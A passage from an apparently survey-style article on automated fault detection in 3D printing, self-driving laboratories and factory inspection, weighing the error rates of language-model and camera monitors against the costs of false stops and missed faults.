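Language models can be used to handle a wider range of faults. Jadhav and colleagues built a system that pauses the printer after each layer while two cameras photograph the object from above and from the front. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, checks the pictures for faults, and other instances of the model retrieve the printer's settings, plan a remedy, carry it out and resume the print. The model also receives pictures of the previous layer so that it does not mistake an old fault for a new one. Jadhav and colleagues compared the system's diagnoses with those of engineers and report that it identified common faults accurately and corrected them without help. The method needs no training pictures, but Brion and Pattinson had already warned that pausing to take pictures slows printing and can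 itself cause faults.

*Hybrid Reasoning for Perception, Explanation, and Autonomous Action in Manufacturing* (Margadji and Pattinson, 2025) presents CIPHER, a later controller from Pattinson's laboratory in Cambridge that works without those pauses. CIPHER is a vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and text and produces commands for a machine. Its language model does the reasoning, and a smaller network estimates the flow of plastic from a picture of the nozzle.

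On 1,000 pictures not used in training, CIPHER's flow estimate was off by an average of 17.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 28.9. The true values ranged from 30% to 300% of the normal flow. CIPHER also correctly classified 88% of the pictures as showing too little, about the right amount or too much plastic. Without the smaller network, its average error was 83 points and it classified only 30% of the pictures correctly.

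These errors are large for a controller. In CIPHER's training labels, a flow below 90% is too low and one above 110% is too high, so an average error could push a normal print well outside the good range. The error is probably smaller near 100%, because the network uses a logarithmic scale. Even so, a controller should wait for several estimates to agree before acting, as CAXTON does.

Margadji and Pattinson tested control on 100 generated pairs of numbers, not on finished prints. Each pair consisted of an estimated flow and the value the printer might report, and the model had to give the command that would restore the flow to 100%. It added only about 0.2 points of error. This shows that the model can do the arithmetic and write a valid command, but not that its corrections improve a printed object. One correction takes about 2.3 seconds, 1.5 for the estimate and 0.8 for the adjustment.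 Margadji and Pattinson concede that conventional controllers are faster and that a language model may not be worth using merely to imitate them.

CIPHER's advantage should be in handling unfamiliar problems. In 100 written scenarios with random combinations of settings, it sometimes proposed changing the temperature or fan speed and sometimes proposed no change. In one case it recommended aborting the print because the faults were beyond repair. Another language model graded the reasoning, so these results also still need to be tested on real prints. Pattinson co-founded a company that sells AI software to manufacturers, and Margadji was due to join it.

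A controller can also repair the object itself. *Defect Mitigation for Robot Arm-based Additive Manufacturing Utilizing Intelligent Control and IOT* (2025) describes a printing robot that found and filled all 49 holes, each 2 mm wide, in a flat test plate. The robot cannot yet distinguish defects from holes that belong to the design, so it could ruin a bracket by filling its screw holes. Comparing each layer with a picture of the intended design, as *Towards Smart Monitored AM* does, might prevent this.

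### Checking the file before printing

Some failures originate in the print file, which lists the movements and settings the printer will follow. *LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divides checking this file among three language models. The first extracts the settings from the file, and the second extracts the recommended ranges from the manuals for the printer and the plastic. Ordinary code then calculates how far each setting lies outside its range, and the third model predicts whether the print will fail and how.

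The test used 200 files for two printers and two plastics. The system classified 87.5% correctly, compared with 59.5% for the best single model doing the whole job. Most of its 25 errors were false alarms, so it wrongly flagged at least 13 of the 40 good files, or about a third. In a workshop where 5% of files are bad, that rate would mean at least six false alarms for every justified one. Some of the good files had unusual settings that happened to work, so everyday files may cause fewer false alarms.

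Even this rate might be tolerable, because a false alarm before printing takes only a few minutes to read and wastes no plastic. But the check cannot predict failures caused by a dirty bed or a knock to the printer, so it can supplement a camera but not replace it.

### When to correct and when to stop

Changing the settings during a print can correct some faults, as long as the plastic already in place is good enough to keep. It cannot fix an object that has come off the bed or plastic that has tangled. In those cases, continuing to print only adds to the waste, so it is better to stop.

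A controller that adjusts a print can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a monitor that stops it. If CAXTON makes a small change by mistake, it can reverse the change after the next few pictures, and the flaw may be slight. A mistaken pause can leave a line across the object and keep the printer idle until someone arrives.

A false correction is harder to notice than a false stop, because it may leave a weak layer inside a part that looks finished. If the part has to carry a load, the controller should record each change and the layer where it happened, so that an inspector knows where to look. A correction can also hide a fault for a while. If a nozzle is slowly clogging, raising the flow may keep the print looking normal on camera until the printer can't push the filament any harder.

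Controllers therefore need limits. Brion and Pattinson capped the size of each adjustment and made the rules for nozzle temperature especially cautious, because the temperature responds slowly and overshooting it is a safety risk. A controller should also stop the print or call someone when repeated corrections bring no improvement or a setting reaches its limit, since changing the settings is then unlikely to fix the fault.

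## Detecting a failed step in an automated laboratory

A failed laboratory step may leave no visible sign, unlike a failed print, which usually leaves a tangle. Much laboratory automation relies on liquid handlers, robots that draw a small volume of liquid into a disposable plastic tip and release it into a well, one of the small cups in a plate. If the tip clogs or draws in air, the robot keeps going, and the well may look much like the wells around it.

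### Why a silent error costs more than a crash

When a robot arm hits a rack, the run stops and the loss ends there, but when a robot dispenses too little liquid, the run continues and produces a plausible result. In a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses each experiment from earlier results, that error can misdirect later experiments. Suppose the laboratory is searching for an additive that strengthens a material, and the robot adds only half the intended dose of the best candidate. The test result is mediocre, so the software moves on to other additives, and perhaps nobody questions the result.

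Many of these laboratories plan experiments with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. Gusev, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory*, warn that once a false signal has misdirected this method, it needs several more observations to recover, and at worst it fails completely. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a case in which an AI-directed synthesis made the intended product along with a by-product of the same mass. The laboratory's mass spectrometer could not tell the two apart, so the system treated the step as successful, carried on and ended up with a complex mixture.

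### Checking before the robot moves

Some errors, such as a plate in the wrong slot, are present before the run begins. In *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers*, Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues (2026) pointed a webcam at an Opentrons Flex, a liquid-handling robot. Their software identifies each item on the robot's deck and compares the layout with the one the experiment calls for. It shows a warning if the two differ, but it cannot stop the run from starting.

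On a correctly prepared deck, the software got 331 of 348 identifications (95.1%) right. Fifteen of the 17 errors involved one aluminium block, which it confused with a similar block in 15 of 29 frames, so more than half the frames would have shown a false warning. That is tolerable when a warning only requires a glance from the operator, but a checker that could block the run would often have held up a good experiment. Requiring a warning to persist over several frames before blocking the run would not reliably have helped, because from one camera position, under one kind of lighting, the software misidentified the same block in all 25 frames. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only warns depends on the operator to notice and respond.

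*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) also checks the robot's instructions. It is designed for the OT-2, a cheaper Opentrons robot that is common in universities and has no sensors for monitoring its pipetting. Before a run, a language model checks the robot's program against 22 rules. One rule requires a fresh tip between any sample containing template DNA and the no-template control, a well that should stay free of DNA so that contamination shows up. A program that breaks this rule runs without an error message but makes the control worthless.

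The test set had 24 programs, 13 with a planted error and 11 supposedly correct ones from Opentrons' tutorials and library. Two of those 11 turned out to reuse tips incorrectly. All five language models caught every planted error. Given the rules, they each wrongly flagged between one and three of the nine correct programs. Without the rules, GPT-4o flagged eight of the nine.

Setty and colleagues call over-flagging "the safe way for a safety checker to be wrong", and for a check before the run they are largely right. A false alarm takes a few minutes and uses no reagents, while a missed error can spoil hours of work. If one program in ten has an error and the check wrongly flags one correct program in nine, half its warnings are false, but they are still worth reading. At GPT-4o's false-alarm rate without the rules, about 89% of the warnings would be false. Scientists would probably stop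 reading them, and real errors would then get through. The perfect catch rate also comes from 13 planted errors that each broke a rule on the list, so it is weak evidence that the check would catch mistakes that no rule covers.

### Watching the pipette

During the run, AEGIS monitors the pipette through a webcam that takes one frame a second. Black card behind the deck makes the tip stand out. For each transfer, the software picks four frames: as the tip draws up liquid, as it travels, as it releases the liquid, and just afterwards. A small neural network, which Setty and colleagues trained on 69 hand-labelled frames, finds the tip and crops the picture around it. The software shrinks each crop to 48 by 48 greyscale pixels, so 9,216 numbers describe each transfer.

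AEGIS then calculates how unusual the transfer looks. It uses principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that can be combined to reproduce most of the variation in a set of examples. Here, 15 patterns account for 97.7% of the variation among 26 normal transfers. The software rebuilds each new transfer from these patterns and measures how far the copy differs from the original:

anomaly score = sum of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

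Dye left in the tip after release does not fit the normal patterns, so the method reconstructs it poorly and the score rises. Setty and colleagues also tried an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and restore pictures. With only 26 examples to learn from, it restored pictures of failures as faithfully as those of normal transfers, which made it useless as a detector.

The typical score on normal wells doubled between two sessions as conditions such as lighting changed. AEGIS therefore calibrates itself on the first six wells of every run, which usually hold standards or controls. It takes the median of their six scores and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from that median. A later well passes without review if its score falls in this range:

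median − 0.7 × MAD ≤ score ≤ median + 0.7 × MAD

The method treats the first six wells as normal. One bad well among them has little effect, but a fault that affects most of them, such as a leaking seal, becomes part of the baseline and can go undetected. Obico's printer software can similarly miss faults in the first minutes of a print.

AEGIS sends wells outside the range, and those where the software found no tip, to Claude Opus 4.7, a vision-language model from Anthropic. In response to a single prompt, the model judges the four pictures from a sceptical, a routine and an expert point of view. If any of the three judgements is "fail", AEGIS pauses the robot. The anomaly score can trigger this review but cannot cause a pause without a "fail" from the model.

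### How well AEGIS works

On recorded transfers, the anomaly score flagged 23 of 36 planted failures (64%) and wrongly flagged 6 of 10 normal wells. It did best when a lot of liquid stayed in the tip, catching all three cases with 75% left behind but only one of three with 25% left. It caught one of six air bubbles. With a smaller pipette, whose tip covers fewer pixels, the share of failures it caught fell to 31%.

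Setty and colleagues report a precision of 79% for this test. However, 36 of the 46 wells in the count were failures, so flagging wells at random would have given a precision of about 78%. In a working laboratory, failures should be much rarer. At a failure rate of 2%, the formula for precision gives:

0.02 × 0.64 / (0.02 × 0.64 + 0.98 × 0.60) ≈ 2.1%

A flagged well would then be hardly more likely to have failed than any other well. Ten normal wells is a small sample, so the true rate of false flags could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. But even at 31%, only about 4% of flagged wells would have actually failed.

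The score contains useful information, since a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen normal well about 80% of the time. The weak results are partly due to the threshold, which the software set for each plate from a single normal well in this test. The live version uses six, which should place the threshold better.

A flag sends the well to the language model rather than stopping the robot directly. At the rates measured offline, about 54 of the 90 wells left on a 96-well plate after calibration would go to the model, and only about one of those would have failed. The number of false pauses depends on how many of the other 53 the model rejects.

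Setty and colleagues tested the whole system on a real OT-2, running each condition five times with one planted failure per run. They compared the default setting with one that sends every well after calibration to the language model.

| Planted failure | Liquid | Caught, default setting | Caught, every well reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid only partly released | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Liquid only partly released | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
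| Liquid only partly released | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not run separately |

Reviewing every well helped with the dyes because coloured liquid left in the tip is easy to see. It did not help when the robot had drawn up nothing, because an unfilled tip looks like one that has emptied properly. The anomaly score can detect this fault from the frame in which the tip should be carrying liquid.

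Water is a more serious problem, because many laboratory reagents are just as clear. In the offline test, the anomaly score caught 8 of 12 failures with water, the same as with red dye. Setty and colleagues attribute the misses in the live test to the narrow calibration range and to the language model, since almost nothing is visible in a clear tip. They suggest adding a camera above the plate to measure the volume in each well after the run.

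The AEGIS paper reports one false pause, when the model classified a normal well of water as a failure. It also mentions a run that was resumed after a false pause on a calibration well, which may be the same event. The 45 runs in the table are too few to establish a false-pause rate. On a plate with 90 monitored wells and a 2% failure rate, AEGIS would catch about one failure if its recall were 60%. To cause no more than one false pause per plate, the language model could misclassify only about 1% of the normal wells. Demonstrating such a low rate would take roughly 250 normal wells with no false pauses.

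Each review costs about 11 cents. Setty and colleagues project that a plate will cost $1.63 at the default setting, which they say sends 15.7% of wells for review, and $10.33 if every well is reviewed. The lower figure looks optimistic. Because of how the MAD is calculated, at least three of the six calibration wells must fall outside the 0.7 MAD range. If later wells vary as much as those six, at least half of them will go for review, and a plate will cost $5 or more.

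In nine paused runs, the robot halted an average of 13.27 seconds after the failed release. AEGIS waits 4 seconds for the frames, and the model takes another 5.5 seconds. The robot then continues until the next point where it can pause, which in these runs was when it dropped the used tip. Stopping then is soon enough if every well gets a new tip. If the robot uses one tip for several wells, it may contaminate the next well before the pause takes effect.

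Setty and colleagues don't let the anomaly score stop the robot, because it would halt good runs over wells that are unusual but valid. Their design implies that over-flagging is unsafe even when it only causes a pause. This caution makes sense because a pause can damage an experiment. Liquid evaporates from open wells and reactions continue, so wells filled before a false pause may no longer be comparable with those filled after it, which is the kind of hidden inconsistency the monitor is meant to prevent.

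Under the language model's prompt, however, one "fail" out of three is enough to count as a failure, which favours pausing. That may suit a staffed laboratory with stable reagents, but for a timed reaction running overnight, marking the doubtful well and continuing would often be better.

### Sensing pressure instead of looking

More expensive liquid handlers monitor their pipetting by measuring air pressure. The contract laboratory Enthalpy Analytical recalled in the biotechnology magazine GEN (2010) that it had once decided it could not trust robots to prepare blood plasma samples, because there was no good way to monitor the pipetting. It changed its view when the laboratory robot maker Hamilton introduced pressure monitoring called TADM.

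Hamilton's *pressure data affecting automated pipetting accuracy* describes a sensor that measures the pressure of the air between the piston and the liquid. As the piston draws liquid up, the pressure falls along a curve that is nearly the same each time for a given liquid and volume. A clot makes the pressure fall much further. If the tube runs dry, the pressure climbs back higher than it should, and foam makes the curve jagged.

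The laboratory sets upper and lower limits around the normal pressure curve from test runs. UniteLabs' *Total Air Displacement Monitoring (TADM)*, a guide from a laboratory software company, describes one mode that only records the pressure and another that stops the piston when the pressure goes outside these limits. The readings come every 10 milliseconds, so the robot can react during the transfer, whereas AEGIS takes 13 seconds. Clear liquids should pose no special problem because the method does not rely on images.

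The laboratory decides what happens next. According to *Control the liquid with TADM*, a post from Hamilton, the robot's program can ignore the error, stop the run, ask the user or try again. It can also mark the sample as faulty and move on to the next, which limits the damage to one sample and keeps a false alarm from holding up the rest of the plate. The post also says users can widen or tighten the limits to minimise false errors. Wider limits will let more partial clots through.

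UniteLabs advises against pressure monitoring for volumes below 10 microlitres, and says the method cannot determine how much liquid the robot moved. Each volume needs its own limits, so the method is impractical when volumes keep changing. A project summary from HSLU, a Swiss university of applied sciences, reports that machine learning identified pipetting anomalies well from pressure curves but missed rare cases such as partial coagulation. The monitoring is also off by default in UniteLabs' software, so a laboratory may have the sensors without using them.

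Faulty monitoring equipment or wrong settings can cause false stops. *Troubleshooting Pressure Monitored Pipetting (PMP) errors*, from the robot maker Tecan, lists broken cables, a missing USB connection and the wrong settings for a liquid among the causes of errors. If the robot has been taught the wrong position for a plate, the tip may come too close to the bottom of a well and trigger an error. Tecan's software can list the transfers to retry after a halt. Retrying works when a cable was loose, but a clot in the sample may block the next tip too.

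A camera can estimate the volume of liquid in a pipette tip, which a pressure sensor cannot. In *A Study on Micropipetting Detection Technology of Automatic Enzyme Immunoassay Analyzer*, Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used pressure to detect a fault and then photographed the tip to estimate how much liquid it held, so that the robot could correct the amount. This order is sensible because the fast pressure sensor checks every transfer and the camera is needed only for the suspicious ones. But Setty and colleagues put the price of machines with pressure monitoring at $100,000 to $300,000, which explains the interest in adding a webcam to a cheaper robot.

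### Marking the data instead of stopping the run

Gusev and colleagues built a monitor that checks high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) runs for air bubbles but never interrupts them. In HPLC, a pump pushes a dissolved sample through a packed column to separate its components. An air bubble can shift, distort or hide the peaks that identify each component. At Emerald Cloud Lab, whose customers run experiments remotely, nobody watches each trace for signs of bubbles.

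The monitor reads the pump's pressure trace after each run and adds the estimated probability of a bubble to the run's record. Gusev and colleagues developed it from about 25,000 traces. Over three rounds, an expert labelled only some of these, including those the model flagged as suspicious or hard to classify. In a later test, the monitor classified 96% of 967 traces correctly and had an F1 score of 0.92, a measure that combines precision and recall.

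These two figures imply that bubbles affected roughly a quarter of the traces in the test. Gusev and colleagues had at first estimated a rate of about 1%, and they report that the real frequency was higher than expected. They then used the model to check the instruments, and report that this revealed systematic problems better than the usual periodic tests. If a monitor keeps flagging runs on one machine, the machine may have a fault such as a leaking pump, so the laboratory should inspect it before raising the threshold.

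The share of marks that are correct still depends on how common bubbles are. If the monitor's errors were split evenly between misses and false alarms, it caught about 92% of affected runs and wrongly marked just under 3% of good ones. On instruments where only 1% of runs have bubbles, about three-quarters of its marks would be false. Discarding every marked run would then lose mostly good data, so planning software should instead repeat the run or give its result less weight.

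If a monitor only marks a run as faulty, the run continues to the end even when the fault is real. In preparative HPLC, which purifies a substance for later use, this can use up the whole sample. A warning afterwards keeps bad data out of the next experiment but cannot recover the material.

### Moving robots out of the way

*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to protect people, whereas the earlier monitors in this section protect samples and data. The system monitors a laboratory at the University of Liverpool where mobile robots carry samples between instruments. It uses ordinary cameras to check for missing lab coats and people who may have collapsed, and infrared cameras to check for abnormal heat.

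Chemist Eye is designed to move the robots during a fire or an accident, because a halted robot might block the way to an injured person or sit beside a fire with a flammable lithium battery on board. When the system detects an emergency, it gives a vision-language model a map of the laboratory and prompts the model to choose where each robot should go. If someone isn't wearing a lab coat, the system stops the robots, plays spoken warnings, and messages staff after ten minutes.

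Munguia-Galeano and colleagues report that the better of two models recognised possible accidents with 97% accuracy, using the most successful set of questions. The pictures showed a person standing normally, or kneeling or crawling to imitate an emergency. The reported performance in deciding what to do was 95%. Both figures come from recordings made in the laboratory and replayed in simulation, so no real robot moved away from a real hazard.

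Real emergencies are much rarer than they were in that test. If the system checked one healthy worker every minute for eight hours and got 3% of the checks wrong, it would raise about 14 false alarms. Some would come from people kneeling to reach a low cupboard. Its best accuracy on the lab-coat check was 97.5%, and a false alarm on that check stops every mobile robot.

The 95% figure needs even more care because it averages the best set-ups, with ten trials of each. In these set-ups, the model chose from a list of locations that ordinary software had already filtered for safety. When the model received the unfiltered list in one fire test, it succeeded in only one of ten trials and placed robots too close to the fire in six. Even with the filtered list, the model that was better at recognising accidents succeeded in moving robots away from an accident in only three of ten trials in one set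 and five of ten in another.

Much of the success therefore came from the filter. Once software has ruled out the dangerous locations, it could probably pick the nearest free one without a language model. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues suggest setting aside safe parking areas in advance, though the robot would still need a safe route there. They conclude that the models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions alone, but show promise for alerting people. Both models, LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-Phi3, are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A current model might read the map much better, but it would still need testing with real robots.

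### Proposed safety architectures

*Safe-SDL* proposes checking each action in simulation before the laboratory carries it out. The system reserves the equipment, simulates the action and compares the predicted result with fixed limits. It acts only if the result is within those limits, then confirms that the laboratory has reached the intended state. In one example, an AI planner planned to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicted a temperature spike of 300 °C, so the system rejected the command, and the planner switched to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. If the simulation had been wrong, the rejection would have delayed the experiment by half an hour but wasted no material.

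For actions already under way, *Safe-SDL* recommends control barrier functions, a method from control engineering that limits how fast a process may approach danger. If *h* is the remaining safety margin and *γ* is a chosen constant, the rule is:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γ* × *h*

Suppose a reactor is 20 degrees below its limit and *γ* is 0.1 per minute. The temperature may then rise by at most 2 degrees a minute, and at 5 degrees below the limit, by at most half a degree a minute. When a command would break this rule, the controller changes the command just enough to satisfy it. A false alarm would slow the experiment instead of stopping it. The method depends on accurate sensors and a good model of the reaction.

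Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a gate that tracks several margins, including temperature, contact force and the distance between the robot and protected equipment. It divides each margin by a fixed scale to make them comparable, then acts on the smallest. The gate also blocks further actions and starts a safe response if a sensor's data are out of date or a device stops sending its regular signal. This precaution is reasonable for a hazardous reaction, but in a routine dilution it could cause a false stop every time the network drops out.

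Zhang and colleagues want the system to log each proposed action, the gate's decision and the device's response, so that an investigator can tell a planner's mistake from a blocked action or a broken instrument. They also want separate reports of how often the gate blocks normal actions and how long it takes to reach a safe state. *Safe-SDL* proposes similar measures, but neither paper reports measured values for them, and Zhang and colleagues say they have yet to run their safety tests.

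## Detecting faults on production lines and in metal printing

Hamilton's liquid handlers can mark a doubtful sample and move on to the next, and many production lines can do the same with a doubtful part. A factory monitor can therefore inform three decisions: whether to reject the part, whether to stop the line, and whether to call a person. People often confuse these decisions, but each needs different evidence. A dent in a can is a good reason to reject that can, but it justifies stopping the line only if the next cans are likely to be dented too.

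| Decision | What justifies it | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of ignoring a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one part | This part is probably bad | One good part scrapped or checked again | One bad part moves on |
| Stop the line | The next parts will probably be bad too | Lost output at every station that has to wait | A run of bad parts |
| Call a person | Someone on the spot could find out more | A few minutes of attention | More bad parts until someone notices |

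In circuit-board factories, an inspection machine photographs each board after soldering and flags suspect joints. An operator checks the flagged boards and makes the final decision. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, studied production data in which about 99% of the flagged items were fine. If every flag stopped the line, almost every stop would be false. But the operator only has to look at each flagged board, so the factory can have the machine flag even slightly doubtful joints.

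According to IMechE's *How visual intelligence can cut the guesswork out of production stoppages*, BMW also uses cameras to check vehicles for defects and assembly errors and alert staff, so that they can deal with problems before the line moves on. The article gives no error rates, and its author works for Axis, which sells cameras. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) describes a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that marks suspicious areas in a picture but leaves the decision to the inspector. That suits the laboratory's work, which often involves custom parts.

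### Overkill and escape

Factories call it overkill when an inspection rejects a good part, and an escape, or missed fault, when it passes a bad one. Overkill resembles a false stop, except that the line may keep running. Tadeja (2025) calls overkill "over-rejection" in *Reduction of Over Rejection at Marking, Orientation, and Package (MOP) Vision Inspection*, a paper on a chip plant in the Philippines.

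Rejecting a good part (overkill) usually looks like a cheaper mistake than passing a bad one (an escape). *Escape vs overkill*, a vendor's blog post, points out that the factory pays for overkill at once in scrap or rework, while an escape may lead to a warranty claim or a recall. But in cars and aerospace, overkill is almost as risky as an escape, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology’s Growing Role In Reducing False Defects*.

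The balance between false rejections and missed faults also depends on where the check is on the line. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) explains that false rejections may matter more if a second inspection can catch missed faults, while missed faults may matter more if the product leaves the factory straight after the check. The paper lists a Bosch production dataset in which 0.6% of the examples are faulty. At that rate, if a check caught 90% of bad parts and rejected 2% of good ones, about 79% of the rejected parts would be good.

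Human inspectors also miss faults. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) notes that people see only a fraction of the carpet at high speed, so they miss more faults as the line speeds up. A camera that covers the whole surface could avoid this, though it might also reject some good carpet.

### When rejected parts should stop the line

Several rejected parts in a row suggest a fault in the process, whereas a single reject is little guide to the next part. A rule such as "stop after three rejects in a row" therefore uses part inspection for process control. It works like a persistence rule, but counts successive parts instead of frames.

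Suppose a camera inspects 10,000 parts a day and normally rejects 2.5% of them, most of which are good. If the line stops after three rejects in a row, and rejects are independent, it will stop by chance about once every 66,000 parts, or roughly once a week. If a tool breaks and ruins every part, and the camera catches 90% of them, the line will stop after about four parts.

The three-in-a-row rule is much slower when a fault affects only some parts. If the reject rate rises to 20%, the line makes about 155 parts on average before three rejects occur in a row. Stopping at ten rejects among the last 100 parts would also cause about one false stop a week, but it would catch this fault after roughly 40 parts. It would react more slowly than the first rule to the broken tool, so a plant might use both.

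False rejects are often not independent, because a dirty lens or a new batch of material affects many parts in succession. If a dirty lens raised the reject rate to 10%, the three-in-a-row rule would stop the line about nine times a day. These stops would be false because the parts were fine, but someone would still need to clean the lens.

### From Toyoda's loom to the line-stop cord

Toyota traces the idea of a machine that stops itself to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group. According to Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*, he completed a power loom in 1897 that stopped when the crosswise thread broke or ran out. A 1905 model also stopped when a lengthwise thread broke. These devices kept looms from weaving damaged cloth unnoticed and let one operator run several looms.

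Toyota calls this principle jidoka, which Toyota's *Production System* loosely translates as "automation with a human touch". A machine stops when it detects an abnormality, and a signboard called an andon lights up to call someone. Workers can also pull a cord when they see a problem.

A loom that stops when a thread breaks is an imperfect model for an AI camera on an assembly line. The camera's score is weaker evidence of a fault than a broken thread, and a false stop delays many people rather than one loom. The cord that workers pull to report a problem suits uncertain evidence better, because pulling it doesn't stop the line at once.

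Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's description of the procedure for stopping the line. Pulling the cord lights a numbered lamp, and a supervisor hurries to that station. The line keeps moving until it reaches the next fixed position, where each worker has finished a complete job. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) puts the delay at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. The team leader and the worker usually solve the problem in that time, and the leader pulls the cord again to keep the line from stopping.

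If the line does stop, it stops between jobs, so nobody has to break off mid-task and perhaps make a new mistake. Only one segment stops, and small stocks of cars between segments, totaling no more than about ten minutes of work, keep the next segment supplied for a while.

An AI monitor could trigger the same procedure. A team leader would then have to walk a short distance to clear a false alarm, and the line would stop only if nobody could clear it in time. On an unstaffed night shift, though, every false alarm would become a false stop.

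The number of alarms is also a poor measure of the number of faults. Lean Blog cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to mistrust between workers and managers at Ford.

Some production lines can resume after a stop without a person restarting them. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot cell that inserts and solders cables on a motor production line. The robot slows or pauses when someone comes close, then resumes by itself. In a run of 5 hours and 10 minutes, it made 108 motors at a nominal 159 seconds each. That leaves about 24 minutes, or 13 seconds per motor, for pauses, slowdowns and handling materials.

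The cell also shows how a monitor can miss a fault. Two of its 324 cable operations failed because the software registered a cable as fully inserted before it was. All the authors work for Neuromeka, the company that developed the system, and the results come from a single run.

### How a detector learns from good parts

Defects are rare and varied, so a factory may have thousands of pictures of good parts but few of any particular fault. Many detectors therefore learn only what good parts look like and flag anything too different. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB.

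The detector starts with pictures of good parts and sets aside one in eight. It randomly brightens or darkens the rest by up to 20%, so that small changes in lighting will look normal later. DINOv3, a large vision network that other researchers trained on general images, then turns each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers describing its appearance. The detector stores a varied selection of these descriptions and discards near-duplicates.

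When a new part arrives, the software describes its patches in the same way and looks up the most similar stored patch for each:

anomaly score of a patch = distance to the most similar patch from a good part

The software calculates this distance at four levels of the network and averages the results. A scratch scores high if no good part had anything like it. The scores form a map of the part, and the software marks the areas that score above a threshold and closes small gaps between them.

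To set the threshold, the software scores the pictures of good parts it had set aside, finds the value that 95% of the scores stay below, and multiplies it by about 1.3 to 1.5. Without the multiplication, the detector would mark about 5% of the area of these pictures and perhaps flag nearly every part. Because the threshold comes only from good parts, it can limit false rejections but gives no assurance that the detector will catch defective parts.

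The method also scores parts by how different they look, not by how harmful the fault is, so a harmless stain may score higher than a dangerous hairline crack. Roming and colleagues report that their detector often fails to flag very thin scratches and missing pieces, such as the contents of an empty vial. An empty space can look normal if good parts have similar spaces elsewhere.

Other detectors try to rebuild each picture from normal patterns, as AEGIS does with pipette tips. INP-Former, a leading detector of this kind, finds the normal patterns in each new picture instead of comparing it with stored ones.

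### Benchmarks under changed conditions

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) confirmed INP-Former's AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD, the standard benchmark. On MVTec AD 2, a newer benchmark with harder products and several kinds of lighting, INP-Former reached only 63.4%.

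Liang and Osorio Rivera found that lighting changed the results by only a few points, so the harder parts and defects account for most of that drop. On MVTec AD 2, SuperADD's F1 score for marking the right pixels was also only slightly lower in a mixture of familiar and new lighting (54.4%) than in familiar lighting (57.4%). Other detectors are less robust. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one called MSFlow lost 51.1% on a measure of how well it located defects.

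Changing the pictures digitally can have a much larger effect. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) tested detectors for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts on unaltered pictures and on pictures that were darkened or zoomed out, which does not change whether a part is missing. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on digitally altered pictures and on photographs of aero-engine blades with real changes in background, lighting and camera angle.

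| Detector | Test | AUROC before the change | AUROC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | Some pictures darkened or zoomed out | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | Some pictures darkened or zoomed out | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| PatchCore | Noise, blur, shadows and other digital changes | 91.6% | 74.4% |
| RD4AD | Noise, blur, shadows and other digital changes | 90.7% | 48.6% |
| PatchCore | Blades photographed under new conditions | 71.9% | 70.3% |
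| GLASS | Blades photographed under new conditions | 72.7% | 55.6% |

SuperADD builds on PatchCore's stored-patch method. PatchCore already performed poorly on the blades before conditions changed, and the real changes made little further difference. A low score on such a test therefore doesn't prove that lighting caused it. Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in conditions.

Efe and Temizel's study shows how such changes could cause false stops. Many good parts in altered pictures got higher anomaly scores than the median defective part in an unaltered one. A threshold that caught half of the defects in normal light would therefore reject many good parts in dim light. Their own detector learned from good pictures and from copies that an AI image editor had changed to break a rule, for example by adding an extra pin. Its AUROC fell only from 93.2% to 92.5%, although it had not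 been trained on darkened or zoomed-out pictures.

### False rejects on real lines

AUROC does not show how many good parts a factory would reject, as *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) points out. Baitieva and colleagues, at Intel and the car-parts maker Valeo, used a more practical measure, the share of good parts each detector would pass if its threshold let 2% of defective parts escape.

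On a dataset of real defects from Valeo, the best of eight detectors passed only 27.6% of good parts and would have rejected the other 72.4%. The worst passed 1.8%. PatchCore had the highest AUROC on this dataset, 88.0%, but passed only 16.5% of good parts.

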